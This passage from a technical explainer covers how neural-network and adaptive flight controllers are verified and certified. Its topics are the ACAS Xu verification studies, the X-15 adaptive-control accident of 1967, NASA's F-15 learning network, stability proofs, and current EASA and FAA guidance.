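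Katz and colleagues decided that the 35 failures of one property were acceptable, because the networks tend to repeat their previous advisory even when the intruder is far away. The property was stricter than it needed to be. The other failure was a real disagreement with the table. Simulations had also revealed it, and the researchers planned to retrain that network.

The proofs are also slightly weaker than mathematical proofs because Reluplex uses ordinary computer arithmetic, which rounds numbers. Katz and colleagues measured the accumulated error and corrected it when it grew too large, but they acknowledge that this does not guarantee a correct result.

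Each proof covers one network at one moment, within a chosen range of inputs. A network that always outputs a turn advisory when the intruder is directly ahead could still output it too late.

### Collisions in the closed loop

To find out whether following the advisories keeps two aircraft apart, engineers have to analyse the networks together with the aircraft's motion. This is closed-loop verification, because each turn changes the inputs from which the networks choose the next advisory. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, did this by starting from a collision and working backwards:

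1. They defined a near mid-air collision as a horizontal distance of less than 500 feet (152 metres) with no vertical separation. They divided all such situations into about 1.27 million groups by position, speed, heading, previous advisory and whether the aircraft were changing height relative to each other.
2. For each group, a program calculated where the aircraft must have been one second earlier.
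3. The program rounded those earlier situations to a grid and ran the network on each grid point. It kept the ones in which the network would have issued the advisory that led to the collision.
4. It repeated this for earlier and earlier seconds. If no situations were left, the aircraft could not have reached that collision. If the program got back to a distance of more than 60,760 feet (18.5 kilometres), where the system is not yet active, it had found a complete path to a collision.

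Because of the rounding, the program only has to run the network, not analyse its nodes, so the network's size hardly matters. *Verifying Low dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* had proposed the same idea for checking single networks.

Bak and Tran assumed perfect sensors, an ownship that followed every advisory at once, and an intruder that flew straight at constant speed, all of which favoured the system. Even so, the program usually found a collision in less than a minute. When they replayed such cases with the original networks and no rounding, the aircraft still collided.

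In one case, the network ordered a turn as soon as the intruder came within range, but the ownship was slow and the turn did not prevent the collision. Bak and Tran suggest that a longer range might fix this. In a more worrying case, the ownship was already moving away from the intruder's path, and the network turned it back into the path. In a third case, the advisory changed from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision, just as the measured angle to the intruder jumped from −180 to +180 degrees. The two values describe the same direction, but they are at opposite ends of the network's input range.

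The analysis covers only the networks, not the table, so it doesn't show which of these collisions the compression caused. If the table gives the same advice in the slow-ownship case, an aircraft following a perfect copy of the table would collide too.

Random testing could easily have missed some of the dangerous encounters. Bak and Tran simulated 100 batches of 1.5 million random encounters between aircraft at the same height, and found an average of 17 collisions per batch. When the aircraft were closing vertically, the average was 0.07, so most batches contained no collisions. In all 150 million encounters at the same height, no ownship that collided flew faster than 452 feet per second (138 metres per second), but the backward search found a same-height collision with the ownship flying at 882 feet per second (269 metres per second).

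The researchers did prove safety for part of the speed range. Under their assumptions, the system with rounding never reaches a collision if the ownship flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second (305 to 366 metres per second). The proof covered 3.7 million cases and took 32 minutes. It has little practical value for most uncrewed aircraft, because these speeds are faster than an airliner's. It also applies only if designers install the rounding step in the aircraft, because the original networks could cause a collision that the system with rounding avoids.

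### Keeping pieces of the table

In *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (2021), Damour and colleagues took the table as the specification and tried to guarantee that a smaller system would follow it. They divided the inputs into boxes with table entries at the corners. A box passed if every advisory the network could issue anywhere inside it also appeared at one of its corners.

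Damour and colleagues began with DeepPoly, a fast tool that calculates outer limits on the network's outputs. Like the sum of 2 in the toy example, these limits can be too wide to prove a property that is true, so they passed the boxes DeepPoly left unresolved to Reluplex and a similar solver, Planet. DeepPoly took about a quarter of an hour per set of networks, and the other solvers took 48 to 63 hours.

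In flight, a small program checks which box the aircraft is in. It uses the network's advisory if that box passed and a stored piece of the original table if it failed. As explained earlier, this arrangement does not lower the assurance level the network needs.

To keep the work manageable, Damour and colleagues assumed that the aircraft were at the same height, with the ownship at 438 feet per second and the intruder at 414 (134 and 126 metres per second). This left 304,000 boxes. They count 24 bytes for each failed box, so dividing the memory they report for failed boxes by 24 gives roughly the number that failed. At equal height the system needs five networks, one for each previous advisory, and each network has 13,305 four-byte weights.

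| | Prototype networks from the Reluplex study | Networks of the same shape, retrained |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes proved | About 263,000 (87%) | About 303,800 (99.94%) |
| Boxes sent to the table | About 40,600 (13%) | About 170 (0.06%) |
| Memory for the failed boxes | 974 kB | 4.1 kB |
| Memory for five networks | 266 kB | 266 kB |
| Total | 1,240 kB | 270 kB |

Training made a large difference even though the networks had the same shape. Damour and colleagues trained theirs on the whole table and deliberately let them memorise it. The older networks may also have learned from a different version of the table, which would make them look worse in this comparison.

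When the speeds vary, the number of boxes rises 121-fold, to 36.8 million, and each needs 40 bytes because it has two more dimensions. If the same shares of boxes failed as before, the pieces of table would take about 196 megabytes for the prototype networks, which exceeds the 120-megabyte target, but less than 1 megabyte for the retrained ones. If each box took as long as before, the slower solvers would need about eight months to check the retrained networks, although many computers could share the work.

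The failure share is 0.06 per cent, but the table could be in control during a much larger share of dangerous encounters. Most of the input space is easy. Beyond 10,000 feet (3 kilometres), 95 per cent of the table's advisories are "clear of conflict". The boxes that needed the slower solvers were mostly in regions where the system orders a turn. At very short range, the scores are so close that a small error changes the choice.

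The guarantee is also looser where the table's advice changes. In 87 per cent of boxes all the corners have the same advisory, so the network must issue it. In the rest, the network may issue any of the corner advisories anywhere in the box. If one corner has "strong left" and another "strong right", the network could alternate between them from one second to the next and still pass. A closed-loop analysis might reveal such behaviour, and Damour and colleagues planned to add one.

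Damour and colleagues justify the fixed speeds as the worst case "most of the time". But in the collisions that Bak and Tran found in random simulations at equal height, the ownship's speed averaged 133 feet per second (41 metres per second) and the intruder's averaged 998 (304 metres per second). A hybrid proved only for two similar speeds gives no assurance about those encounters.

Even a hybrid proved for all speeds would be only as safe as the table, which did not prevent every collision in simulation. This limit is reasonable if regulators have already approved the table, since the network then adds no new danger. To support certification, Damour and colleagues built an assurance case, a structured argument that links each safety claim to evidence. Gabreau, Gauffriau and colleagues continued this work in *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques* (2022),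 using the draft standard of the joint American and European committee, but cautioned that the final standard might differ.

### Functions without a table

A vision network is harder to verify than ACAS Xu because it has many more inputs and no reference answers for them.

Dividing the inputs into boxes quickly becomes impossible as the number of inputs grows. Halving the range of each of five inputs gives 32 boxes. Daedalean's runway extractor receives images of 128 by 128 pixels, and halving each pixel's brightness range gives 2¹⁶³⁸⁴ boxes, a number with more than 4,900 digits. Bak and Tran acknowledge that rounding the inputs works only when there are few of them.

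Solvers like Reluplex are less affected by the number of inputs, because they work on the nodes. The difficulty depends mainly on the network's size and the property being checked. Today's tools can handle networks larger than the 300-node ones checked in 2017. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) presents a framework, based on Reluplex, for convolutional networks, the type that TaxiNet and many other image-processing systems use. It still cites the ACAS Xu results as the sign that the technique has potential for real networks.

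But even a solver that could handle a network of any size would need a property to prove. For ACAS Xu, an engineer can write "if the intruder is directly ahead, order a turn" as limits on five numbers, but nobody can write "if the image shows a runway" as limits on 16,384 pixels, for the same reason that nobody can write the detector's detailed requirements.

Engineers can instead prove that small changes to a particular input do not change the output. Katz and colleagues did this for five inputs of one ACAS Xu network. At one of them, they proved that no change of up to 0.025 in any of the input values would alter the advisory, but they found a change of up to 0.05 that did. The same kind of proof for a runway image would show that slight noise cannot move the estimated position by more than a set amount. It would cover only images very close to the one tested, and it would not show that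 the original estimate was right, so a network that places every runway three pixels too far left could pass.

Researchers can reduce the number of inputs by searching over a simulator's few settings instead of pixels, as Chakraborty and colleagues did for TaxiNet. The simulator can then replace the missing table during testing. However, an aircraft cannot store the simulator's answers as a backup for a real runway, because it would need to know its position to look them up.

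Closed-loop verification may be more useful for the conventional parts of a vision system. TaxiNet's controller, for example, takes only the network's two estimates as input. Engineers could work backwards from the edge of the runway, as Bak and Tran did from a collision, to calculate how much error in those estimates the aircraft can tolerate. They would still need testing and an independent monitor to find out whether the network stays within that limit.

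## X-15 and F-15: aircraft whose controls adapted in flight

The tests and proofs described so far apply to networks that stay fixed in flight. The FAA calls a function that keeps changing in service "learning AI", and engineers cannot check every version of it. Two NASA research aircraft flew with controls of this general kind. The X-15's controls adjusted a few numbers by a simple rule, which played a part in a 1967 accident that killed one of its pilots. A modified F-15 used a neural network in the mid-2000s.

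### How the X-15 adjusted its gains

The X-15 was a rocket plane that a B-52 bomber released at about 45,000 feet (13.7 kilometres). It could reach six times the speed of sound and climb above 350,000 feet (107 kilometres). The air there is so thin that moving the tail surfaces has almost no effect, so the pilot turned the aircraft with small rockets. During the descent, the tail surfaces quickly became effective again. The controller therefore had to move them much more in thin air than in dense air.

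The *gain* is the strength of this reaction, for example how many degrees the tail moves for each degree per second of unwanted rotation. Designers can store suitable gains in a table and look them up by airspeed and altitude. The third X-15 instead had a Honeywell controller, the MH-96, that found its own gains. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) describes how it worked:

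1. A simple model turned the pilot's stick movement into a desired rate of rotation. The desired rate approached the commanded one with a time constant of half a second in pitch and a third of a second in roll.
2. The controller multiplied the difference between the desired and measured rates by the gain, and moved the tail accordingly.
3. A circuit called the gain changer looked for a small, fast oscillation, which appears when the gain is almost high enough to make the aircraft unstable.
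4. If the oscillation was weaker than a preset level, the gain changer raised the gain. If it was stronger, the gain changer lowered it.

*Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, by Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, gives the signal that drives the gain as y = |G(δ)| − k, where δ is the controller's output, G is a filter that passes only frequencies at which instability would appear, and k is the preset level. The gain falls when y is positive and rises when it is negative.

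Stability depends roughly on the gain times the tail's effectiveness, so if the tail becomes eight times as effective, the gain has to fall to an eighth of its value. The gain changer could find the right value without measuring airspeed or air density, because the oscillation showed where the limit was.

The MH-96 used adaptive control, not machine learning. It adjusted one gain for each of three axes by a rule that engineers had written, with no network or training examples. The accident is still relevant to systems that learn in service because the MH-96 changed its own behaviour according to a signal it measured in flight. A network that learns in flight does the same with many more parameters, and it also depends on the signal meaning what its designers assumed.

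### What misled the gain changer

Several things could make the oscillation look stronger or weaker than it was:

| Cause | Effect on the signal | Effect on the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Electrical noise, turbulence, structural vibration or sharp stick movements | Adds fast signals that resemble the oscillation | Falls too low |
| Slack in the mechanical linkage | Keeps small oscillations from reaching the tail | Rises too high |
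| Large, slow commands that push the electronics to their limits | Hides the oscillation | Rises too high |

NASA found that the gain was not at its ideal value most of the time, though the pilots usually did not notice. The pilots rated the aircraft better than the other two X-15s for flight outside the atmosphere and for re-entry, because the high gain damped oscillations before the air became dense.

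The errors were more serious when the gain was too high. On two flights, the aircraft briefly became uncontrollable in roll. On one of them, the pilot made a fairly modest pitch command with some roll while the pitch gain was at its maximum. The controller commanded the tail to move faster than its limit of 26 degrees per second, so the tail lagged. The lag made the aircraft less stable, and the resulting oscillation grew until it sustained itself. The X-15 used the same two tail surfaces for pitch and roll, so the pitch commands left no movement for roll control.

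Engineers had already added a filter and a limiter so that slow stick movements would have less effect on the gain. These helped when a pilot's command added a misleading component to the signal, but they could not recover an oscillation that saturated electronics had hidden.

Redundancy did not solve this problem either. The MH-96 had two channels, each with its own gain changer, and parallel fixed-gain channels that kept the gain from falling too low. If one channel failed, the other raised its gain to compensate. This worked well against broken components. In 65 flights, only two persistent failures affected performance, and the pilot noticed only one of them. But both channels moved the tail through the same actuators, so if the actuators reached their limits, both gain changers could set the wrong gain at the same time.

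### The accident of 15 November 1967

Major Michael Adams was flying the third X-15 on its 65th flight. The times below come from *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, by Barshi, Statler and Orr, and most of the altitudes come from NASA's biography *Michael J. Adams*.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:30:07 | The B-52 releases the X-15 at 45,000 feet (13.7 km). |
| 10:31:07 | Near 90,000 feet (27 km), electrical arcing in the motor of a wing-tip experiment disturbs the aircraft's electrical system. This continues until 10:33:53. |
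| 10:31:28 | Adams reports computer and instrument malfunction lights. |
| 10:31:40 | He starts rocking the wings for an experiment, but further than planned. The nose begins to drift to the right. |
| 10:32:28 | He reports losing the pitch and roll dampers. |
| About 10:33 | The aircraft peaks at 266,000 feet (81 km), pointing 15 degrees off course. |
| 10:33:05 | Adams takes manual control of the small rockets with the left-hand stick. |
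| 10:34:01 | He reports a spin, which began at about 230,000 feet (70 km) and Mach 5. |
| 10:34:30 | The aircraft comes out of the spin at 118,000 feet (36 km), upside down in a steep dive. |
| 10:34:37 | The MH-96 starts to oscillate and drives the tail back and forth at its maximum rate. |
| 10:34:54 | The aircraft begins to break up, near 65,000 feet (20 km). |

The electrical fault came first, in an experiment that managers had not required to pass environmental tests because they did not consider it critical to the flight. Barshi and colleagues conclude that the arcing set off the accident and left Adams without reliable control while it lasted. The arcing would also have been a bad signal for an adaptive controller. In one case in NASA's 1971 report, electrical noise lowered the gains so much that the pilot switched from automatic to manual rocket control.

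The pilot's errors explain why a degraded aircraft was flying sideways. The accident board blamed the heading error on distraction, a misread display and possibly vertigo. The main attitude instrument had two modes, and Adams's control movements suggest he read it as if it were in the normal mode when it was in the other. Barshi and colleagues treat disorientation as speculation, and found no evidence that it affected him during the climb or the experiments. The controllers on the ground had no heading display, and told him he was in "real good shape" 36 seconds before he reported the spin.

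The adaptive system contributed most clearly to the accident after the spin, when, according to NASA's biography, Adams had a good chance of rolling upright and landing. Air pressure in the standard atmosphere rises about elevenfold from 118,000 feet down to 65,000 feet. Allowing for the aircraft's loss of speed, the force the tail could produce grew about eightfold in 24 seconds, so the gain needed to fall sharply. But the tail was already oscillating at its maximum rate, and the gain changer did not reduce the pitch gain.

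Accounts differ slightly on what broke the aircraft. NASA's 1971 report attributes the break-up to the loss of damping and control, which let the motions left over from the spin continue until they overloaded the structure. Barshi and colleagues attribute it to loads from the rapidly oscillating tail surfaces. Either way, the MH-96 caused the loss of an aircraft that might have recovered, though it had not caused the heading error.

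Barshi and colleagues think Adams could probably have prevented the oscillation by disengaging the MH-96 when he took manual control, as he was supposed to. The last safeguard therefore depended on a pilot who already had an extremely high workload.

Controllers that do not adapt can also oscillate. *Operational Experiences and Characteristics of the X-15 Flight Control System* (Tremant, 1962) reports similar oscillations with the X-15's earlier stability system, mainly in roll. But pilots of the other two X-15s selected the gains themselves, so a corrupted signal could not raise them. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes the accident as the only one in aerospace flight to kill a crew member on a vehicle with adaptive flight control.

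### Simulating the flight again

Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky (2010), in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited*, examined how the MH-96 and the aircraft's motion might together have led to the crash, and whether a modern adaptive controller could have prevented it. Their earlier conference paper, mentioned above, describes a simulation that represents the electrical disturbance as an 80 per cent loss of effectiveness in the right tail surface, 80 seconds into the flight.

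With the MH-96, the simulated aircraft drifted about 15 degrees off its heading, left its planned path near the peak and entered a spin. The gains also oscillated. When the researchers replaced the MH-96 with their own controller, the simulated aircraft completed the flight despite the same failure. They concluded that all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights would have ended safely with modern controllers.

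The simulation supports only a weaker conclusion, that a large loss of control on one side could have caused much of what happened. In the simulation, the wings did not rock excessively and the aircraft never recovered from the spin, whereas Adams did recover. A conventional control program stood in for the pilot, so the simulation could not reproduce a pilot misreading a display. The model also omitted sensor behaviour.

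*The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) uses reconstructed flight data and emphasises how failures of electrical power, flight control and instruments affected the pilot's decisions. That account fits the known events better because it includes the misleading information Adams received. A better adaptive controller might have prevented the final oscillation, but it could not have shown him which way the aircraft was pointing.

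### A neural network on the F-15

NASA's Intelligent Flight Control System was meant to help a pilot keep control after damage or a failed control surface. NASA tested it on the NF-15B, a modified F-15 fighter with small extra control surfaces, called canards, ahead of the wings.

The conventional part of the system turned the pilot's commands into desired rates of roll, pitch and yaw. It then used a stored model of the aircraft to calculate how far each control surface should move. If a surface failed, the stored model no longer matched the aircraft, and the actual rates differed from the desired ones. The neural network learned a correction from this difference and added it to the conventional commands. It learned during the flight rather than from a prepared set of examples.

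The network was simple compared with one that interprets images. It multiplied measurements and commands together to form a set of terms bᵢ, gave each a weight wᵢ, and added them up to obtain the correction Σ wᵢbᵢ. If e is the measured rate minus the desired rate, a simplified form of the learning rule is:

dwᵢ/dt = −G (e bᵢ + L |e| wᵢ)

G sets the speed of learning. The first part of the rule changes each weight in the direction that should reduce the error. If the nose rises too fast, for example, the rule adds a nose-down correction. The second part pulls the weight back towards zero, with a strength set by L.

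The second part also limits the damage from a bad signal. Suppose a sensor fault keeps e positive and bᵢ stays at 1. Without the second part, the weight would keep changing as long as the fault lasted. With the second part and L = 0.5, the weight settles at −2, where the two parts cancel. A larger error would make it reach −2 sooner but not go any further. When e is zero, the weight stops changing.

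Engineers added several safeguards outside the network:

- **Restricted flight conditions.** Pilots used the network only at speeds and altitudes where the aircraft had enough strength and height to survive a bad command.
- **Limits on the network's commands.** The allowed band could move slowly to follow a gradual change in the correction, but it blocked a sudden jump. A wider fixed range limited how far the band could move.
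- **Automatic disengagement.** The system switched the network off if its commands stayed at their limit for too long or left the permitted range. The pilot could also switch it off.
- **Reversion to the conventional controller.** After disengagement, the aircraft returned to control laws that did not depend on anything the network had learned.

The moving band was a compromise between allowing large corrections and blocking errors. Real damage may require a large correction, which the network can build up over several seconds, while a software error is more likely to cause a jump. But a slowly drifting sensor also produces a gradual change, which the band would follow until it reached the limit of the fixed range.

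### Flights with simulated failures

*Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project* (Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, 2007) reports tests in which software held one half of the horizontal tail still. Because only the other half moved, a command to raise the nose also rolled the aircraft. Pilots then flew in formation with and without the network's learning, a task that requires small, accurate corrections.

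The system was intended to make a damaged aircraft easier to fly, and its learning generally improved the pitch response. But it made roll harder to control, because the pilots experienced a tendency towards *pilot-induced oscillation*, in which a pilot's corrections arrive too late and increase the motion they are meant to stop.

A pilot also adapts to a damaged aircraft by learning how far to move the stick. If the network changes how the aircraft responds to the stick at the same time, what the pilot has just learned may no longer be right. This can make handling worse even when the network is reducing its measured error.

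In another test, engineers changed the movement of the canards to make the aircraft less stable in pitch. Bosworth reported that learning improved stability and brought the aircraft's response closer to the desired one. However, the network's weights kept changing as the pilot manoeuvred, instead of settling on a correction for the failure. Results from testing the network after ten seconds of manoeuvring would therefore not have applied to the network a minute later.

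These flights are good evidence that a neural network can learn something useful in a real aircraft within seconds. The failures were simulated, though, so the pilots could return the aircraft to normal by ending the test. A pilot whose aircraft was actually damaged would revert to a conventional controller that would also perform poorly with the damage.

### A bad signal and a tight limit

The F-15 network and the MH-96 both relied on a measured signal for information about the aircraft. Damage can cause a difference between the desired and measured rotation rates, but so can turbulence, a faulty sensor or a command that the control surfaces can't carry out. If a pitch-rate gyroscope reads one degree per second too high, a network that removes the measured error makes the aircraft rotate one degree per second too slowly, and after ten seconds the nose is ten degrees too low.

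A conventional controller that sums errors over time can make the same mistake. Comparing several gyroscopes usually reveals a single faulty one. With a learning controller, the wrong correction also remains in the weights after the sensor recovers, so the aircraft flies with a visible error until the network unlearns that correction.

The obvious defence is to limit what the network can command. The limit must be high enough for the network to correct the failure and low enough for the aircraft to survive a completely wrong command.

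Suppose a stuck surface causes an unwanted pitch acceleration of 8 degrees per second squared. The monitor needs one second to disengage a faulty network, and the aircraft can tolerate a change in pitch rate of 5 degrees per second in that time. The safe limit on the network's correction is then 5 degrees per second squared, which leaves three-eighths of the unwanted acceleration uncorrected. If the monitor could react in half a second, the limit would rise to 10 and the network could correct the whole failure. But a faster monitor has less time to distinguish a wrong correction from a necessary one, so it will probably more often disengage the network needlessly.

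Damage makes it harder to set a limit on the adaptive system's corrections, because it increases the correction the aircraft needs and usually reduces the control movement available for recovering from a mistake. A limit that engineers chose for a healthy aircraft may therefore be too low to compensate for the damage and still high enough for a wrong correction to be dangerous.

The right limit can also depend on flight conditions, as it did on the X-15. The MH-96 had a maximum gain, but a gain that was useful in thin air was dangerous at lower altitudes. Engineers could have made the maximum fall as air pressure rose, but the controller would then have needed reliable air pressure measurements or a good estimate. NASA had considered it an advantage that the MH-96 didn't need such measurements. On Adams's flight, the computer that processed flight data had already reported a malfunction.

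Adaptation can also hide the signs pilots use to notice a problem. The X-15's controller corrected the change in pitch when the landing gear came down, and NASA reports that pilots missed this sign that the gear had moved. A network that compensates for a slowly failing actuator could likewise keep the aircraft flying normally until the controls can move no further. The crew therefore needs to know whether the network is on and how large its correction has become.

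### Freezing learning and bounding parameters

One safeguard is to freeze the network's weights when the signal it learns from is likely to be misleading, such as when sensors disagree, a control surface reaches its limit, or the error is too small to distinguish from noise. Freezing keeps the correction the network has already learned but prevents it from learning more from bad data.

The method works only if the frozen values remain suitable. If the MH-96 had frozen its gains as soon as the tail reached its maximum rate, the pitch gain would have stopped rising but stayed high as the air became denser. Reverting to a low fixed gain would have been safer. A designer therefore has to decide separately when to stop learning and what values to use afterwards.

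Engineers can also let learning continue but bound the parameters. The controller that Dydek and colleagues designed does this with an additional term in its learning rule. The term is zero until the parameters' combined size, ‖θ‖, exceeds a chosen maximum, θ_max. It then pulls them back with a strength proportional to (1 − ‖θ‖/θ_max)², which is small just above the maximum and grows quickly beyond it. The bound stops the parameters from growing indefinitely, but engineers still have to show that every allowed combination is safe.

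The controller also corrects for the limits of the tail surfaces. If it commands 40 degrees from a surface that can move only 30, the missing 10 degrees cause an error that learning cannot remove. The controller estimates this part of the error and learns only from the rest, which handles one kind of misleading signal well. However, the published model limits how far the surfaces can move, not how fast, and the X-15's trouble came from the limit on speed. The simulation therefore does not show that the new controller would have handled the saturation that occurred in 1967.

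### What a stability proof assumes

Engineers usually use Lyapunov's method to prove that an adaptive controller is stable. They define a quantity V, similar to energy, that grows with the errors in the aircraft's motion and in the weights. If they can show that V never increases, neither error can grow without limit.

A controller with one weight is enough to show how this works. Let e be the tracking error, v the difference between the weight and its ideal value, and φ the measured quantity that the weight multiplies. Suppose the aircraft and the learning rule follow these equations, in which a, b and G are positive:

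de/dt = −a e + b φ v

dv/dt = −G φ e

Let V = e² + (b/G) v². Differentiating V and substituting the two equations gives:

dV/dt = 2e(−a e + b φ v) − 2b φ v e = −2a e²

The terms containing v cancel, so V never increases, no matter how wrong the initial weight is or how fast the network learns.

Now suppose the sensor adds a constant offset d to the error. The network learns from e + d, and the result becomes:

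dV/dt = −2a e² − 2b φ v d

The last term can be positive, so V can increase when e is small. When this happens, the network's weight is moving away from the right value even though the aircraft appears to follow its commands well. The original proof is still correct, but it no longer applies to this aircraft.

The proof also assumes that an ideal weight exists and stays constant, that a surface pushes the aircraft in the expected direction, and that commands take effect without delay. The proof allows G to be any size, but with a delay, fast learning can cause an oscillation. More advanced proofs remove or weaken some of these assumptions. In *Adaptive control of time-varying systems with gain-scheduling*, Jang, Annaswamy and Lavretsky prove that the errors stay bounded if the commands change slowly enough.

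Dydek and colleagues rely on a proof of this kind for their X-15 controller. They chose ten reference conditions along the planned flight path and did not try to cover every condition the aircraft could reach. An aircraft in a spin, or descending at right angles to its path, may be far from all ten. Even a bounded error can be large enough to overload the structure, so engineers need to compare the bound with the aircraft's limits.

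Conventional flight controllers have gain and phase margins, which measure how much the gain or delay can increase before the aircraft becomes unstable. These margins come from linear theory and do not directly apply to a controller that changes itself. Researchers have proposed substitutes, but the lack of agreed measures has been a major obstacle to certifying adaptive control.

### Later flights

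Later designs try to get some of the benefit with less freedom to adapt. Hovakimyan, of the University of Illinois, lectures on L1 adaptive control, which has flown on piloted aircraft. It separates the speed of adaptation from robustness by estimating changes in the aircraft quickly but filtering the resulting command, so that fast variations do not reach the control surfaces. The filter reduces the risk of oscillation but delays the response to sudden damage.

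NASA kept testing adaptive controllers after the F-15. In September 2010, pilots flew a small-scale transport aircraft to compare a robust conventional controller with and without adaptation. NASA also tested adaptive controllers on a full-size F-18, including one designed for its Space Launch System rocket. Like the MH-96, the rocket's controller lowers its gain when it detects an unwanted oscillation. But it raises the gain when the vehicle follows commands poorly, whereas the MH-96 raised it whenever the oscillation was weak. The rocket's controller only multiplies the gain of a conventional controller, within fixed bounds, and changes that gain little in normal flight.

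In *Neural-Fly*, O'Connell, Shi and colleagues (2022) at the California Institute of Technology trained a neural network on 12 minutes of data from a small drone flying in different winds, then kept most of the network fixed. In later flights, the drone adjusted only a small set of coefficients that combined the network's outputs, and it followed its path accurately in winds stronger than those in the training data. Developers can test the fixed part before flight, and the adjustable part is simple enough for a stability proof. The proof depends on the fixed part's outputs being able to represent the new conditions. A damaged propeller or a faulty position sensor might produce an error that no combination of those outputs can correct.

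## What American and European rules ask for

Aircraft designers in the United States and Europe must already show that each system does its job and that its failures stay within the limits set for their severity. By early October 2026, neither the FAA nor EASA had issued final rules on what evidence about training would meet this requirement. EASA is writing general requirements first, while the FAA is working out the evidence with individual companies and plans to generalise from that experience. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, compares the two approaches. The three work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, all of which would benefit from a single process.

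### Europe: a proposed rule and interim guidance

The European Union's AI Act came into force in August 2024, and EASA has to apply it together with aviation's own safety rules. In a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) describes its main response, a notice of proposed amendment known as NPA 2025-07. The notice, published on 10 November 2025, is a non-binding draft of detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, issued for comment. It covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics for systems that assist people or cooperate with them (Ryan, 2026). Comments closed in March 2026, and as of September EASA had not answered them. EASA plans a second proposal that will adapt the general framework to particular areas of aviation.

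Until these rules are final, applicants work from EASA's Concept Paper. Issue 02, published in March 2024, covers machine learning that assists people or works with them. EASA states that the paper is not yet definitive guidance, but it can still affect a project because EASA may refer to it in a Certification Review Item, which records how an applicant will deal with an unusual issue.

The main duty is learning assurance. The applicant must show, with adequate confidence, that "errors in a data-driven learning process have been identified and corrected". Bezzecchi and colleagues list the objectives behind this duty, and most of them correspond to a particular way in which learning fails:

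| Subject | What the applicant has to show | Failure it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The datasets suit the intended conditions and meet stated requirements for completeness, accuracy and correct labels | Gaps and wrong labels |
| Performance | The model reaches its targets on independent data that reflect real operation | A model that is not accurate enough |
| Generalisation | There is a quantified limit on how much worse the model may do on new inputs | Memorised examples |
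| Robustness | Noise and small changes to the input do not cause unacceptable errors | Sensitivity to minor disturbances |
| Installation | Converting the model for the aircraft's computer does not degrade it | Errors introduced after training |
| Traceability | Engineers can follow each version of the model back to its raw data | Faults whose cause nobody can find |

Applicants must also declare the domain in which the function is meant to work and show that it performs safely there. They must record data in service so that they can monitor safe use, keep the safety assessment up to date and investigate accidents. EASA advises regulators to ask how an applicant will detect and manage "performance degradation, data drift, cyber threats, misuse, incidents and unexpected behaviour". Data drift is another name for dataset shift, so the question covers a model that was right at delivery but became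 wrong later.

EASA accepts that engineers may never fully understand a network's internal logic. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that, in that case, "additional safety measures are expected to mitigate residual risks". An independent position check like the GPS monitor for TaxiNet could be one such measure.

The amount of evidence needed depends on the design assurance level and the AI level, which describes how people and the system share the work. A level 1 system assists a person, a level 2 system can act automatically under human oversight, and a level 3 system works with little or no human intervention. The taxiway sign detector would probably be level 1 if it only announced signs, level 2 if it could brake and the pilot could override it, and level 3 in an aircraft that taxied without a pilot. Its design assurance level would also rise with each of these steps.

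Issue 02 has a chapter on adjusting the objectives to the risk, and EASA wants the effort to match the safety risk and how much people rely on the system. The same principle applies to AI tools that developers use on the ground. EASA suggests a tool may need no qualification if someone independently verifies all of its output. The network that found runway corners for LARD 2.0 would meet this condition only if people checked every corner it found.

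Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will at first accept only models trained offline with labelled examples, and none in items at level A or B, the strictest levels. It will also not lower a learned component's level simply because the component is part of a larger system. Designers who hoped to use runtime assurance to bring a learned function down from level A to level C would therefore need a stronger argument than the presence of other components.

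EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 03 of the Concept Paper in June and took comments until 12 August. The proposal adds symbolic AI, reinforcement learning and level 3 applications, in which the responsible person may be remote or absent. Developers can still freeze a model trained by reinforcement learning before delivery, so this addition does not by itself provide a route to approval for functions that keep learning in flight, like the F-15's network.

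### The United States: agreement project by project

The FAA's July 2024 roadmap sets out a strategy and creates no new requirements. The FAA expects its existing rules for aircraft systems to be adequate for learned AI, because they specify results rather than a design method. It acknowledges that its guidance on software and electronic hardware is not adequate for such AI, because that guidance depends on tracing every part of a design to a requirement. To fill this gap, it wants companies to begin with functions whose failure would have only minor effects and to agree on the evidence in an *issue paper*, a document written for one project.

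Collins Aerospace took this route with a function that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, a small neural network replaced an algorithm that needed a lot of computing power. Collins chose the function because it was level D and a pilot would always make the decision. The company first gave the FAA a paper covering the network's design, operational design domain, data, training and test results. The two then agreed on a method of showing compliance, which the FAA approved as an issue paper. As in Europe, being part of a larger piece of software did not reduce the assurance the network needed.

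The project shows that an applicant can agree on evidence for a neural network under existing American rules. It is a weaker precedent for a camera system because Collins's network replaces a calculation, as the ACAS Xu networks do, so engineers can use the original algorithm to produce as many correct answers as they need. The FAA plans separate studies of networks that replace difficult mathematics and networks that interpret images or the aircraft's surroundings.

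The FAA would monitor a learned function in service under the aircraft's normal programme for continued operational safety. If conditions moved outside the range the designer had considered, the designer would have to deal with the change as for any other system. Data collected in flight could reveal faults quickly, but a company can update its model only as often as it can assure each retrained version.

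The FAA gives learning AI a lower priority. It expected assurance methods for such systems to remain in early research for more than three years, and suggested that the systems might need new regulations, such as rules for active monitoring or repeated certification. There is therefore no settled method for certifying a successor to the F-15's adaptive network.

The two regulators also describe the human role differently. EASA writes of "human-AI teaming" at level 2. The FAA wants engineers to treat AI as an algorithm or computer, and holds that it cannot be a copilot or a member of the crew. The practical reason is that the FAA holds the designer responsible for the performance of a learned function that takes over a pilot's task. The FAA also warns that pilots may expect the machine to fail as a human would, when its failures are quite different. EASA's term also leaves the designer responsible,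 but it leads applicants to put more effort into explaining how people and the system will share decisions.

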